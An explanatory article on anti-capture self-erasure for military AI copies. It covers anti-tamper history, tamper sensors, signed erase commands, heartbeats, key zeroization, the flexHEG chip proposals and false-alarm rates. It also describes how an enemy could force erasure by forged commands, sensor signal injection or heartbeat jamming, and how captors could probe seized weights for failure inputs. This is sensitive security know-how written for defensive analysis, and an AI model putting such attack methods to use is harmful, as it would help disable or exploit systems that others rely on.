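# AI copies that erase themselves when captured, and the risk of a faked capture signal

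## What is anti-capture self-erasure, and why build it into AI copies?

Anti-capture self-erasure is a design in which a machine destroys its most valuable contents when it detects signs that an enemy has seized it. In an AI system, those contents are the model weights, the numbers learned in training that hold the model's abilities. An AI copy is one running or stored instance of a model, including its weights. An owner can put identical copies in hundreds of drones, vehicles, ships and server rooms. With self-erasure, a seized copy wipes its weights, or the key needed to read them, without needing a person on the spot to give the order.

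No publicly known AI force has copies that erase themselves when captured, but the idea has precedents. Soldiers have long burned codebooks and wrecked guns they could not carry off, and engineers build protections into equipment that an enemy may capture. These precedents involve equipment, so applying them to AI copies is an inference.

### What armed forces fear from capture

The US military calls the engineering side of this anti-tamper. Huber and Scott (1999), in *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*, defined it as work meant to prevent or delay the exploitation of critical technology in US weapons. Arthur Huber, an Air Force officer, and Jennifer Scott, a missile analyst, were writing to persuade. They reported that many program managers did not address anti-tamper unless their instructions required it.

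In both historical cases, an enemy obtained a military technology and copied it. In 1915 Anthony Fokker gave German aircraft a mechanism that let a machine gun fire forward through the spinning propeller, and Germany took control of the air. Then a German pilot got lost in bad weather, and the Allies captured him and his aircraft behind French lines. They quickly copied the mechanism and then built a better, hydraulic one. In the 1950s the Soviet Union obtained the technology of the American AIM-9 air-to-air missile and reverse-engineered a near clone, which NATO called the Atoll.

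An enemy can also benefit from captured technology without building anything. Huber and Scott opened their article with a fictional scenario in which an uncrewed aircraft's engine fails deep in enemy territory. The aircraft crashes almost intact, leaving an apparently undamaged missile in full view. The missile beats enemy jamming only because of special algorithms in its processor. If the enemy extracts them, it can update its jammers and soon eliminate the advantage in the air.

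Current policy adds a third harm, the alteration of a system by someone who has reverse-engineered it. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive last amended in December 2020, lists this after countermeasures and unintended technology transfer. The clearest example would be a captor who modifies a captured weapon and uses it against its former owner.

The protection doesn't have to work forever. Huber and Scott saw little sense in costly protection for a custom chip that commercial products would match within three to five years, and they doubted that a program with a $50 million development budget should spend $10 million to gain five years of safety. The department still wants cost-effective protection, scaled to the damage a compromise would do and to how exposed the system will be.

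Huber and Scott felt free to list only a few anti-tamper techniques, including opaque coatings on chips, encryption of software, and components that destroy themselves beyond reconstruction after use or under certain conditions. Experience had already shown that explosive charges are dangerous for this purpose, because equipment goes back to depots for repair and the charge goes off whether a technician or a thief opens the cover. US policy was to acknowledge anti-tamper but disclose nothing about its details beyond generic examples like these, so a self-erasing part in an existing weapon could easily escape public notice.

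The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designers of weapons with some autonomy to include appropriate anti-tamper mechanisms in hardware and software. The level of protection depends on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or interference by unauthorized parties, and the choice of mechanism is left open. The directive also requires AI-equipped weapons to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, meaning deception by false signals, so a self-erasure mechanism would have to meet both requirements. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or cyberspace capabilities. An AI copy that only plans or analyzes on a server would come under the general anti-tamper directive if the department classed its weights as critical program information.

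The text of 3000.09 may soon change. When the Congressional Research Service (2026) reviewed the policy in March, it had last been revised in January 2023. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) described the update as still pending in late July. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version has appeared in news reports since.

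Besides relying on built-in protection, troops also destroy equipment by hand. In April 2026, US special forces entered Iran to rescue the weapons officer of an F-15 that Iranian forces had brought down. A US official told Reuters that the rescuers had to destroy at least one of their own aircraft after it malfunctioned (Stewart and Alaa El-Din, 2026, *US special forces rescue second F-15 airman from Iran*). The Wall Street Journal reported that they destroyed two, both MC-130J transports equipped for covert missions.

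US troops destroyed two of their own aircraft during a rescue in Iran to keep them out of Iranian hands, according to New York Times and CBS News reports cited in the Hindustan Times' *US destroys two of its own aircraft to pull off Iran rescue*. NDTV's *US Military Blew Up Its $100 Million Aircraft In Iran. Here's Why* pointed to the classified communication and navigation systems on board, and to a precedent in the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Iran at first claimed to have downed the planes. Its joint command later said the Americans had destroyed them to spare President Trump embarrassment.

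In Iran there were people on the ground to lay the charges, but uncrewed equipment often has nobody near it. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, reported that a remote crew flew a drone for nearly ten minutes without power before a forced landing, and that the United States then destroyed it. To destroy it, somebody had to know where it was and be able to reach or strike it in time. An owner with hundreds of machines scattered over a war zone cannot count on that, so self-erasure starts to look attractive.

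### What changes when the captured thing is an AI copy

Captured hardware takes time to copy. Soviet engineers who had an AIM-9 missile to study still needed a factory, materials and skilled workers to build their own. Copying model weights requires none of these. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file and owns suitable computers can run the model at full strength without understanding how it works.

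An AI copy that must keep working when jamming cuts its link has to carry its own weights, which exposes them to capture. Otherwise, the owner could keep the weights on its own servers and have machines in the field query them remotely.

The captor can also question the copy unobserved, as often as the available computers allow. Unlike a human prisoner, who tires, lies and remembers earlier interrogations, the copy can be returned to exactly the same starting state before every question. The captor can run it through a million battlefield situations and note the ones in which it withdraws, fires or mistakes a decoy for a target. Having the weights also allows a more precise search than trial and error, because the captor can calculate how a small change in an input would shift the model's output and follow that calculation step by step toward an input that makes the model fail.

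Whatever defeats the captured copy will probably defeat the others, because identical weights given identical inputs compute the same result, apart from any randomness the designers add and anything the copies have stored since deployment. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables many units at once because they share a design or a channel. The missile in Huber and Scott's scene had the same problem on a smaller scale, since one processor would have revealed the anti-jamming routine that all missiles of that variant relied on. A captured AI copy would expose everything the model does.

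Capture also makes a copy easier to alter. The captor can retrain the weights for its own purposes, and may be able to pose as a friendly machine if the copy's communication keys are stored on the same hardware.

The old argument about timing still applies to part of the loss, because AI models age fast and a stolen one may soon be worth little as a product. But as long as the owner keeps that model in the field, the captor can use the stolen copy to predict how the force will behave.

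The owner loses very little by erasing a copy that an enemy really has seized. The machine is already lost. Erasure adds the loss of whatever the copy had recorded since its last contact, and of the slim chance of getting it back in working order. The owner still has the same weights on every other machine. By contrast, blowing up one of the transports in Iran, which NDTV valued at over $100 million each, leaves the owner with one aircraft fewer.

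This case for erasure is weaker if a captor can get the same weights elsewhere. Huber and Scott warned that a special lock on the front door will not protect the back gate. If spies can steal the weights from the developer's servers, or if the owner built the force on a model that anyone can download, erasure in the field protects only what is specific to that copy: its orders, its keys and any extra training it received for the job.

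Before today's language models existed, writers explored a related idea in whole brain emulation, hypothetical software that would reproduce a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favor groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Individual copies are expendable in both cases, but a self-erasing weapon needs only an erasure mechanism, not a willingness to die.

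Two later works discuss theft more directly. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg linked the danger of brain emulation to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. They thought emulation was more likely to destabilize relations between states if computing power proved easy to steal. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which forecasts an economy run on emulated workers, treats the theft of minds as a hazard because a thief could put a stolen copy to work.

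These sources discuss a technology that nobody has, and the stolen copies they describe are persons with interests of their own. The sources lend some support to the claims that a copy is worth stealing and that its group can spare it, but they offer little guidance on whether a weapon should erase itself or what signal should trigger the erasure.

### Missed capture and false erasure

A self-erasing copy can fail in two ways. In a missed capture, someone seizes the copy and it fails to erase itself. In a false erasure, an accident or an enemy causes the copy to erase itself when nobody has seized it.

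Missed captures are hard to tolerate because a single one exposes the whole force. Suppose an owner fields *N* copies, an enemy seizes each with probability *p*, and the erasure mechanism fails on a seized copy with probability *m*. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one set of weights leaks is

1 − (1 − *pm*)^*N*

If there are 1,000 copies and each has a 1% chance of being seized, the enemy can expect to take about ten. Without self-erasure (*m* = 1), a leak is almost certain. A mechanism that fails one time in twenty lowers the chance to about 39%, and one that fails one time in a hundred lowers it to just under 10%. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence understates the owner's risk in one respect, because an enemy who learns how to stop the erasure on one copy will use the method on the next. Still, the formula shows why a designer would want a very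 sensitive mechanism, and why the pressure to make it sensitive grows with the number of copies.

A more sensitive erasure mechanism causes more false erasures. If it fires at the first jolt, opened panel or lost radio signal, it will seldom miss a capture, but it will occasionally wipe a copy because a truck hit a pothole or a technician opened the wrong case. If the designer requires more evidence before erasure, a careful captor has more time to extract the weights. Better sensors can ease this tradeoff, but with any given set of sensors the designer has to choose how much of each risk to accept.

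In peacetime, a false erasure is mostly a nuisance because the owner can reload the weights. Reloading requires a working link or physical access to the machine, and in a war the owner may have neither.

The stakes are highest for retaliatory forces, such as missile submarines, which are meant to deter an attack by being able to survive it and strike back. Scattered AI copies look suited to this role because an attacker would have to find and hit most of them, and the owner can tolerate losing some. Nobody has disclosed a retaliatory force made of AI copies. In a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The same report described a targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, according to which the speed of future war may require completely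 autonomous systems.

A retaliatory force's strength depends on how many copies still work after the attack. If a captured copy fails to erase itself, the enemy can learn from it how to beat the survivors. But a false erasure also weakens the force, because it removes a working copy. An accident will usually remove only one, but identical copies share a trigger, the event or signal that sets off self-erasure. An enemy who learned to fake that trigger could make all the copies erase themselves without attacking any of them.

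Such a weakness would breach an existing principle of US policy. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the June memorandum says the government must have a guarantee that no vendor or adversary can disable a fielded AI system without federal knowledge and approval. Designers of a self-erasing copy deliberately build in a way to disable it, so they could honor the guarantee only by ensuring that an enemy cannot trigger the erasure.

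## How does a machine detect seizure and erase itself?

Self-erasure happens in three steps. First, a sensor registers a change, such as a cut wire or a missing radio message. Then a circuit or program determines whether the change indicates a capture. If it does, the machine destroys its weights or the key that unlocks them. Each step can fail separately. A sensor can miss a fine drill, a decision rule can misclassify a hard landing as a break-in, and an erasure can stop halfway if the battery dies.

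Nobody has published the design of a self-erasing AI weapon, so the working examples come from hardware security modules, the small hardened computers in which banks and certificate authorities keep their most important secret keys. Engineers have proposed similar protection for AI chips, but most of those designs have not been built.

### The four kinds of trigger

Engineers have the most experience with detecting physical intrusion. A switch under the lid can register when someone opens the case. A more thorough design lines the walls with a mesh of fine conductors and measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes when someone cuts or drills through it.

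A captor can seize a machine without opening it. For example, enemy soldiers could tow a vehicle into a hangar and leave its computer's case shut. A security module would lose little, because its keys are still inside and it works only for people with the right credentials. But an AI copy may keep reacting to whatever passes in front of its cameras, so the captors could study its behavior for weeks before opening the case.

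An owner who learns of the seizure can send an erase command. The machine has to check that the command is genuine, usually by its digital signature. The owner signs the command with a private key that never leaves headquarters, and the machine checks the signature with a matching public key. An enemy who reads the public key out of a captured machine can't use it to forge commands, because it only verifies signatures. A counter or time stamp in each command lets the machine reject a recording of an old one. With this trigger, a person decides whether to erase the machine and can use evidence its sensors can't provide, such as video of soldiers overrunning a convoy. But the owner has to notice the capture in time and still have a working link, which a captor can cut by moving the machine into a metal-lined room.

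To cover that case, the owner sends a signed message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and the copy erases itself if too much time passes without one. Mercury Systems' *Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture* (2026), a defense supplier's summary of its own white paper, describes drones that neutralize their data the moment they lose contact or detect tampering. Taken literally, that would be drastic, since a drone can lose contact by flying behind a hill. In practice, a designer has to choose how long the copy will wait without contact before erasing itself.

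*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a proposal for building checks into AI chips, describes a milder version. The chip would need a new license periodically, perhaps every three months, and without one it would stop working but erase nothing. The license can arrive by any channel, so the chip needs no internet connection.

Any such scheme needs a clock that the captor cannot stop. Petrie and Aarne consider a secure real-time clock and, as an alternative, a counter of processor cycles. They point out that an operator can get around the counter by leaving the chip idle to save its remaining time for later. A captor could do the same by switching the machine off at once and restarting it in a laboratory with most of its time left.

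The fourth trigger is the copy's own assessment of its surroundings. The simplest version is a location check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a chip could refuse to operate unless it can verify that it is close to trusted landmarks. In a more ambitious version, the AI model itself would use camera images, overheard speech and odd instructions to judge whether strangers have taken the machine. This could detect the seizure of the vehicle in the hangar, but it leaves the decision to the model, whereas the other designs leave it to a fixed circuit, a timer or a person.

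### How security modules erase their keys

The main public rules on erasure come from FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. The standard calls erasure zeroization and defines four security levels. According to a summary by atsec (2019), a company that tests products against the standard, Level 1 requires only production-grade components. Level 2 adds an opaque covering and tamper evidence, so that an inspector can see if someone has interfered. Level 3 is the first to require the module to react to an intruder, with a strong enclosure and a tamper response on covers and doors. At Level 4 the detection and response must surround the whole module, so drilling through a side wall should trigger the response just as opening the door would.

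AMD's *Physical Security*, a chip maker's guide to the standard, describes the response as the immediate zeroization of all unprotected "sensitive security parameters", the standard's term for keys, passwords and similar secrets. The module can therefore keep secrets it has already encrypted under another key, as long as it erases that key.

Instead of opening the case, an attacker may push the hardware outside its normal operating range to make it misbehave. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack of this kind on a chip's startup check. The attacker replaces the chip's built-in software, then disturbs the supply voltage exactly when the chip checks the software's signature, so the check wrongly passes. To counter such attacks, a Level 3 module must either have protection against abnormal conditions or pass tests under them, according to atsec (2024). A Level 4 module must have the protection,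 along with defenses against induced faults. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a vendor's guide, names voltage and temperature as the conditions to watch at Level 4. These requirements address a real attack, but a failing power supply or an unheated truck in winter could also trigger the protection.

Products meet these rules in very different ways. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), a research paper on detecting intrusion with radio waves, quotes the public documentation of certified devices. One has a hard metal case with a removable cover and an internal switch that zeroizes the secrets when the module powers on or off. Another constantly monitors for tampering, using a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature. According to the paper, the simple switches are too weak against a sophisticated attacker, and the elaborate modules are costly and inflexible.

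Active sensors need electricity, and an attacker's obvious first move is to cut it. Designers therefore add a battery to keep the sensors working without the main supply. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) reports that batteries shortened the life of the first generation of protected enclosures, and that the battery-backed designs were also more sensitive to their environment.

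The designer then has to decide what happens when the battery runs out. If the machine keeps its key, a captor can wait for the sensors to lose power and then open the case without triggering erasure. If the machine erases the key, a flat battery has the same effect as a capture. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on protecting AI chips, listed the second option among its ideas, with loss of power triggering the destructive response. That option protects better against theft, but a machine stored in a depot all winter could lose its key when the battery ran down.

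The final step, erasing the secrets, is harder than it sounds. *Tidying Up*, an engineering post about erasing a type of memory that stores secrets in microscopic fuses, explains that the chip has to blow the fuses a few at a time because each one takes a lot of charge. A small fraction may not blow. If power fails partway through, some secrets remain readable, so the battery has to power the erasure as well as the sensors. The standard requires the chip to overwrite every secret with zeros, ones or random data, and the chip must also be able to confirm reliably whether it has finished.

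Another approach removes the battery and much of the chain. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a measurement of the tiny manufacturing differences that make each object unique. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring a version in which the machine computes its key from measurements of its own enclosure each time it starts. Drilling through the enclosure changes those measurements, so the machine computes the wrong key, even if the power was off during the drilling. The damage itself destroys the key, so no circuit has to trigger an erasure.

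That protection creates a new problem, because enclosures also change when nobody is attacking them. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* describes the dilemma that the key has to survive ordinary environmental changes but still fail after an attack. A PUF is also slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that generating the key might take seconds, while active sensors respond in closer to milliseconds. A machine that may be attacked while running would therefore probably need both.

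### Why designers erase a key and not the weights

Erasing the weights themselves takes too long. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1 terabyte. A drive that writes 5 gigabytes per second needs 200 seconds to overwrite it. A captor who pulls out the drive after ten seconds keeps 95% of the model. Flash drives can also leave old data behind after an overwrite, because they spread new data over spare cells.

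If the machine has kept its stored weights encrypted from the start, it can make the whole terabyte unreadable by destroying the 256-bit key, which occupies only 32 bytes. The captor still has the drive, but to read it would have to find the right key among about 10^77 possibilities, which no computer can do by trial and error.

To run the model, however, the machine decrypts the weights stored on the drive and loads them into working memory. In an AI accelerator, the specialized chip that does the calculations, this is usually high-bandwidth memory stacked close to the processor. Erasing the key leaves this decrypted copy intact, so a captor who can keep the power on and read the memory doesn't need the key.

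One remedy is to encrypt the working memory too. Petrie and Aarne estimated the cost for Nvidia's H100, an accelerator that moves about 3 terabytes per second to and from its memory and can perform about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second. At roughly 75 operations for each byte, encryption would take

(3 × 10^12 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 11%

of the chip's computing power. Purpose-built circuits might lower that figure. The processor would still have to decrypt each weight before using it, so the weights would exist in readable form inside the chip for a moment, where they are much harder to get at.

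The other remedy is to wipe the working memory, which is quicker than wiping a drive because the memory is much faster. An H100 with 80 gigabytes could in principle overwrite all of it in under 30 milliseconds. A one-terabyte model would occupy at least 13 of these accelerators, which could all overwrite their memory at the same time. But the accelerators have to be powered and responding to commands. Cutting the power also clears working memory, though not instantly. Petrie and Aarne specify that when an accelerator is restarted to clear its memory, the power must stay off long enough for the data to fade.

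The key can also leak before the erasure starts, because it has to travel from where the machine stores it to where the machine uses it. *Anti-Tamper Radio* cites earlier work in which researchers recovered the disk-encryption keys of Windows computers by reading the signals on the wires between two chips. A self-erasing copy would need to keep that whole path inside the protected enclosure.

Erasing the key leaves the encrypted weights on the drive. If the owner has a backup of the key and a safe way to deliver it, they can revive a copy after a false erasure by sending 32 bytes instead of a terabyte. Without a backup, erasing the key is as final as destroying the drive.

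### The flexHEG proposals for AI chips

The most detailed public designs for this kind of protection on AI hardware come from the flexHEG project, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the two 2025 reports already mentioned. The main purpose of the designs, which is unrelated to weapons, is to let states and companies prove things about how they use AI chips without revealing their secrets. For example, they could prove that nobody has trained a model above an agreed size. This works only if the chip's owner can't tamper with it, so the hardware must withstand an attacker who has it on a workbench.

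In this design, a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can check what goes in and out, encrypt it, and sign statements about it. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and their memory. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a response mechanism wipes the secret information on both chips, including the private key that signs the statements. It can optionally also disable the AI chip permanently.

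Petrie and Aarne base the response on what the owner fears. To protect confidential data, they would delete all data and keys and make sure others find out, so that nobody keeps trusting a compromised machine. One way to alert others is to have each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, and to have a technician investigate any that stops sending it. Unlike the heartbeat described earlier, this signal travels from the machine to the owner, and its absence does not trigger erasure.

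Permanently disabling the chips addresses a different worry, that an owner will openly break the rules and want to keep using the chips. The reports list several ways to do this. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, reported a demonstration of physical self-destruction on a GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI models.

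In a footnote, Petrie and colleagues specify that the parts that detect and respond to tampering should work independently of the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set them off remotely. The guarantee processor handles the license check. A missed license therefore makes the chip stop, which the owner can reverse, and only physical evidence of tampering at the machine itself leads to destruction. An armed force that wanted its copies to erase themselves on command, or after a missing heartbeat signal, would have to give up this separation, at least for the key.

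The proposals were far from finished. The 2024 memo rated the readiness of its components between level 2 and level 6, and aimed to bring them all to level 7 or above, roughly the stage at which a prototype works in realistic conditions. It aimed for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The 2025 reports set a 2027 target for deployment, but their roadmap concentrates on enclosures that show evidence of tampering, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be faster and simpler to build than enclosures that react to it. They treat a responsive enclosure strong enough to stop a hostile state as a possible separate project.

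This is difficult partly because a single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through a wall that is supposed to have no openings. The enclosures may also be too weak. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the top FIPS 140 rating, sold by two companies. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne still thought that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures of the day, and states are the kind of opponent armed forces would face.

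Petrie and colleagues discuss uses close to this one. They suggest that governments could require exported chips to wipe their memory and storage if tampered with, in case a foreign state seizes them. For early systems, they describe a makeshift version in which a server wipes its memory when simple sensors detect unauthorized access. They also suggest, more speculatively, putting flexHEG chips in drones to verify claims about how the drones are configured, but they warn that it would be very hard to make sure nobody swaps the chip out once a war begins.

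The reports offer little guidance on false alarms. Petrie and Aarne include infrequent false positives among their 25 design goals, because false alarms would disrupt the data center, but they don't say how infrequent. Some of their other advice would make false alarms more likely. They suggest a distributed network of sensors, each able to set off the response independently, to avoid a single point of failure. An attacker would then have to defeat every sensor, but any one faulty sensor could wipe the machine.

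Repairs cause similar trouble. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open an enclosure after it is sealed, but they note that the more accelerators it contains, the more likely it is that one will need repair. Their solution is to include spares and leave broken parts in place. Spares cost money in a data center, and on a drone they also add weight.

### How often would a copy erase itself by accident?

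There is very little public evidence of accidental zeroization, and an owner who has lost a key this way has little reason to publicize it. The closest documented case is from Germany in 2009. *HSM outage causes root CA key loss* (Kelm, 2009), a mailing-list post, quotes a news report that the operators of the electronic health card system lost their root key when the security module holding it failed. A root key sits at the top of a chain of trust and signs the certificates that everything below it depends on. Without it, the operators could neither issue new certificates nor revoke old ones. The report did not mention a tamper alarm, so this isn't a known case of zeroization, but it shows how much an organization can lose along with a single key, even when no attacker is involved.

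With no measured rate to go on, an invented example can at least show the shape of the problem. Imagine a force of 1,000 AI copies whose owner replaces each one after it erases itself. On any given day, each copy has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The enemy seizes 100 copies a year, and the mechanism detects 95% of those seizures. Over a year the expected numbers are

false erasures: 1,000 × 0.001 × 365 = 365

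true erasures: 100 × 0.95 = 95

Only about one erasure in five follows a real capture. This is a base-rate effect: a sensor that is right on 99.9% of ordinary days still produces mostly false alarms, because ordinary days vastly outnumber captures. The daily false-alarm rate would have to drop from 0.1% to about 0.026%, or one false alarm per copy every ten and a half years, for false erasures to be as rare as true ones.

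A well-built mechanism might do far better than 0.1% a day, but its designer would have to demonstrate that in field conditions. For a rough comparison, Petrie and Aarne mention Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 accelerators. The run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about 0.05% per accelerator per day, and confirmed hardware problems accounted for 78% of the unexpected ones. Most of those faults would never have disturbed a tamper sensor, but Meta's chips were in a data center, while copies in the field would face vibration, dust, bad power and temperature swings.

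In this example, when a copy reports that it is erasing itself and then goes silent, the odds are still four to one that nobody has captured it. An owner who ordered a strike on the remains each time would mostly be bombing its own broken equipment.

The calculation also assumes that the owner replaces every lost copy. If the force is cut off for 90 days, the same false-alarm rate removes about 86 of the 1,000 copies even if the enemy does nothing. Those losses would be gradual if the alarms were independent, as the calculation assumes. But identical machines often share the same weather, battery batch and software, so a single cold night or bad update could set off many of them at once.

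## How can an enemy fake or force the trigger?

An enemy who wants to wipe many copies at once can forge the owner's erase command, take over the system that sends genuine commands, stage the physical signs of a break-in, or block the heartbeat. If the copy itself judges whether strangers have taken it, the enemy can also try to deceive it. The evidence comes from research on electricity meters, sensors and tamper-resistant hardware, so applying it to AI copies is again an inference.

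### Forged commands and stolen command systems

To forge an erase command, an enemy must get a message to the copies and make that message look genuine. The second can be trivial. Anderson pointed out in *Who controls the off switch?* that common protocols for industrial equipment have no authentication, so anyone who can send a message to a device can operate it. If an armed force's erase command also lacked authentication, a single forged message could wipe every copy that received it.

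Digital signatures remove most of the danger of a forged capture signal. To forge one, the enemy would have to steal the owner's private key or find a flaw in the software that checks signatures. Either would work on every copy that trusts the same key or runs the same software, but both are hard to do. Cryptography helps more against forgery than against any other way of setting off the trigger.

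An enemy can take over the command system by controlling the computer that signs the commands, or a person with access to it. The enemy's commands then carry genuine signatures, so every copy obeys them.

Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria worked through this case for smart electricity meters, which the supplier can switch off remotely. Britain was due to replace 47 million meters, according to the blog post announcing their paper, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Who controls the off switch?* (2010). In the worst case they described, an attacker takes over the central control system and orders every meter to cut the supply. The attacker then makes the meters change their keys, so the company can't simply order them back on. A backup key in a vault would help if an outsider had stolen the regular one, but Anderson and Fuloria doubted it would be enough if the attacker had got a job at the energy company.

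An attacker could shut off a prepaid electricity meter without sending a switch-off command, by raising the price high enough to use up the customer's credit almost at once. An AI copy that accepts software updates has the same weakness, because a bad update can disable it as thoroughly as an erase command. The owner therefore has to guard every kind of message that could stop a copy from working.

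NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes a similar objection to remote shutdown. It calls kill switches in the company's processors "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and argues against any single point of control. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to object, since rules requiring kill switches would cover the chips it sells, but the meter example supports its point about single controls. Wiped AI copies would also be harder to restore than the meters. An electrician can bypass a meter with a piece of cable, but a copy without its key is useless until the owner delivers a new one.

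### What a signature can't prove

A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. This matters a lot when the message comes from a sensor.

*I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* proposed two ways to make the readings of mobile devices trustworthy, because users can easily fabricate them, for example to claim a false location. Signing a reading would stop someone from changing it after the sensor had produced it. But if an enemy shakes a drone whose motion sensor signs every reading, the sensor will sign an accurate record of the shaking. Nothing in that record shows whether captors are driving the drone away or someone is only imitating that motion.

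An enemy may be able to fake the trigger without shaking the device. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) surveyed attacks that use sound, light or radio waves to make a sensor report something that isn't happening. They found demonstrations on drones, cameras, hard drives and medical devices, none of which required touching the target. They argue that cryptography has mostly secured communication between digital devices, but "there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself", because the weakness lies in the conversion from a physical quantity to an electrical one. They also noted that all the attacks publicly reported by then had taken place in laboratories. It is unclear how well such attacks would work against a hardened enclosure in a war zone.

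To stage a break-in, an enemy has to control the conditions around a machine, and can usually reach only one machine at a time. A larger enclosure can raise that number. Petrie and Aarne observe that larger enclosures are quicker to design, and that in the extreme case one could surround an entire data center. They warn that an attacker who defeats a large enclosure gets access to many processors at once. An attacker who instead wants to set off the alarm could wipe every copy inside with one staged break-in.

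A heartbeat trigger erases the copy when an expected message fails to arrive, so an enemy can force it by blocking the signal. The copy can't authenticate a missing message because there is nothing to sign. It receives the same silence whether captors have put it in a metal-lined room, a jammer is drowning out the signal, its antenna has snapped, or a missile has hit headquarters. Cryptography does stop a captor from using forged heartbeats to prevent a stolen copy from erasing itself, but it can't ensure that genuine heartbeats arrive.

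To exploit this, the enemy has to control the radio link or the transmitter. A jammer affects the copies it can cut off from the signal. If the force has only one transmitter, destroying it cuts off every copy.

An enemy may be able to force the trigger by blocking a message rather than forging one. Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, an invited essay published after ISIS captured American-made tanks and helicopters from the Iraqi army in Mosul, suggested that weapons should stop working after a set date unless they receive a coded "renew" signal from a satellite. The essay acknowledged that a switch that works when it shouldn't, perhaps because an enemy has hacked it, is a bigger worry than one that fails, and it pointed to well-tested digital signatures as a way to build the system. Signatures would keep a thief from forging a renewal, but they wouldn't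 stop an enemy from disabling a legitimate crew's tank by jamming its renewals.

### How long the silence has to last

Research on networks of small devices shows why a designer can't fix this simply by making the copies wait longer before erasing themselves. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) describes a system in which a leader device issues a new secret heartbeat in every time period. Each device needs the previous heartbeat to obtain the next one. If a device misses one heartbeat, the network locks it out and treats it as physically compromised.

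The reasoning behind this is that an attacker has to take a device offline for a while to open it and extract its secrets. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) lists several other systems that rely on the same assumption. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer estimated that such a break-in typically takes between hours and weeks in a specialized laboratory. For their system to be secure, the heartbeat period δ can be at most half the time a break-in takes:

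δ ≤ *t*_attack / 2

Suppose a break-in takes ten hours, so the period can be no longer than five. Any ten-hour outage then contains at least one complete period, so ten hours of jamming will lock out a healthy device just as it would a captured one. An enemy who knows when the periods start needs only five hours. If the owner shortens the period because captors have learned to work faster, jamming gets easier too.

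Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer acknowledged that nobody can prevent an attacker who is physically present from jamming signals or cutting wires. They also recognized that the leader was a single point of failure, so they added a way for the other devices to elect a new one. That would restore the heartbeat if an enemy destroyed the transmitter, but it wouldn't reconnect a device that the enemy had cut off from all the others. They didn't regard jamming as a threat to the system's security, because an attacker can't use it to make a compromised network look healthy.

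*Anti-Tamper Radio* takes the same view of hardware. Its system monitors the pattern of radio waves inside a metal case and wipes the secrets if the pattern changes. Jamming would also trigger the wipe, according to the paper, "so that the attacker gains no advantage". This is correct if the attacker wants to steal the secrets, but an attacker who wants to disable the machine could do so by jamming it.

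*Provably safe systems* (2023), a proposal for AI systems with mathematically provable safety, recommends hardware that can disable itself when someone tampers with it, which prevents an adversary from taking over the hardware. But the paper warns that attackers could use this mechanism for denial of service, which means stopping a system from working. It mentions this only in passing and doesn't estimate the risk.

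### Why a low false-alarm rate is little comfort

Engineers test a tamper alarm by counting how often it goes off under ordinary conditions. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), which develops the radio idea further, states the usual goal that expected, legitimate conditions shouldn't set off the response, because that would leave the device unusable when nobody had attacked it. This goal doesn't cover an enemy setting off the response on purpose, so a device can meet it perfectly and still be easy to disable.

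The alarm in the original *Anti-Tamper Radio* experiment had no false positives in testing, but the researchers say a jammer would set it off. They monitored a running server for ten days in a busy office building while a robot pushed a needle one millimeter thick through holes in the lid. They set the alarm threshold so that no legitimate measurement counted as tampering. With their best instrument, the system still detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 holes. Nearby wireless traffic caused no trouble, and they expected the metal case to give some protection against interference.

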